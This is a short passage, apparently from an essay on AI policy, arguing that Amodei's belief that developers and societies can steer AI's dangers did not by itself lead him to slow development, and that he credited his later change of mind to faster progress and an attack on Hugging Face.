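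Amodei's later change of mind suggests the opposite. He attributed it to faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, not to any essay, though his account may be incomplete because he was also answering critics inside and outside his company. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that how dangerous AI turns out to be is largely up to its developers and the societies that govern it. He had apparently believed this for years, including in the January when he called a substantial slowdown untenable. Believing that people can steer the transition was therefore not enough to make him slow down.
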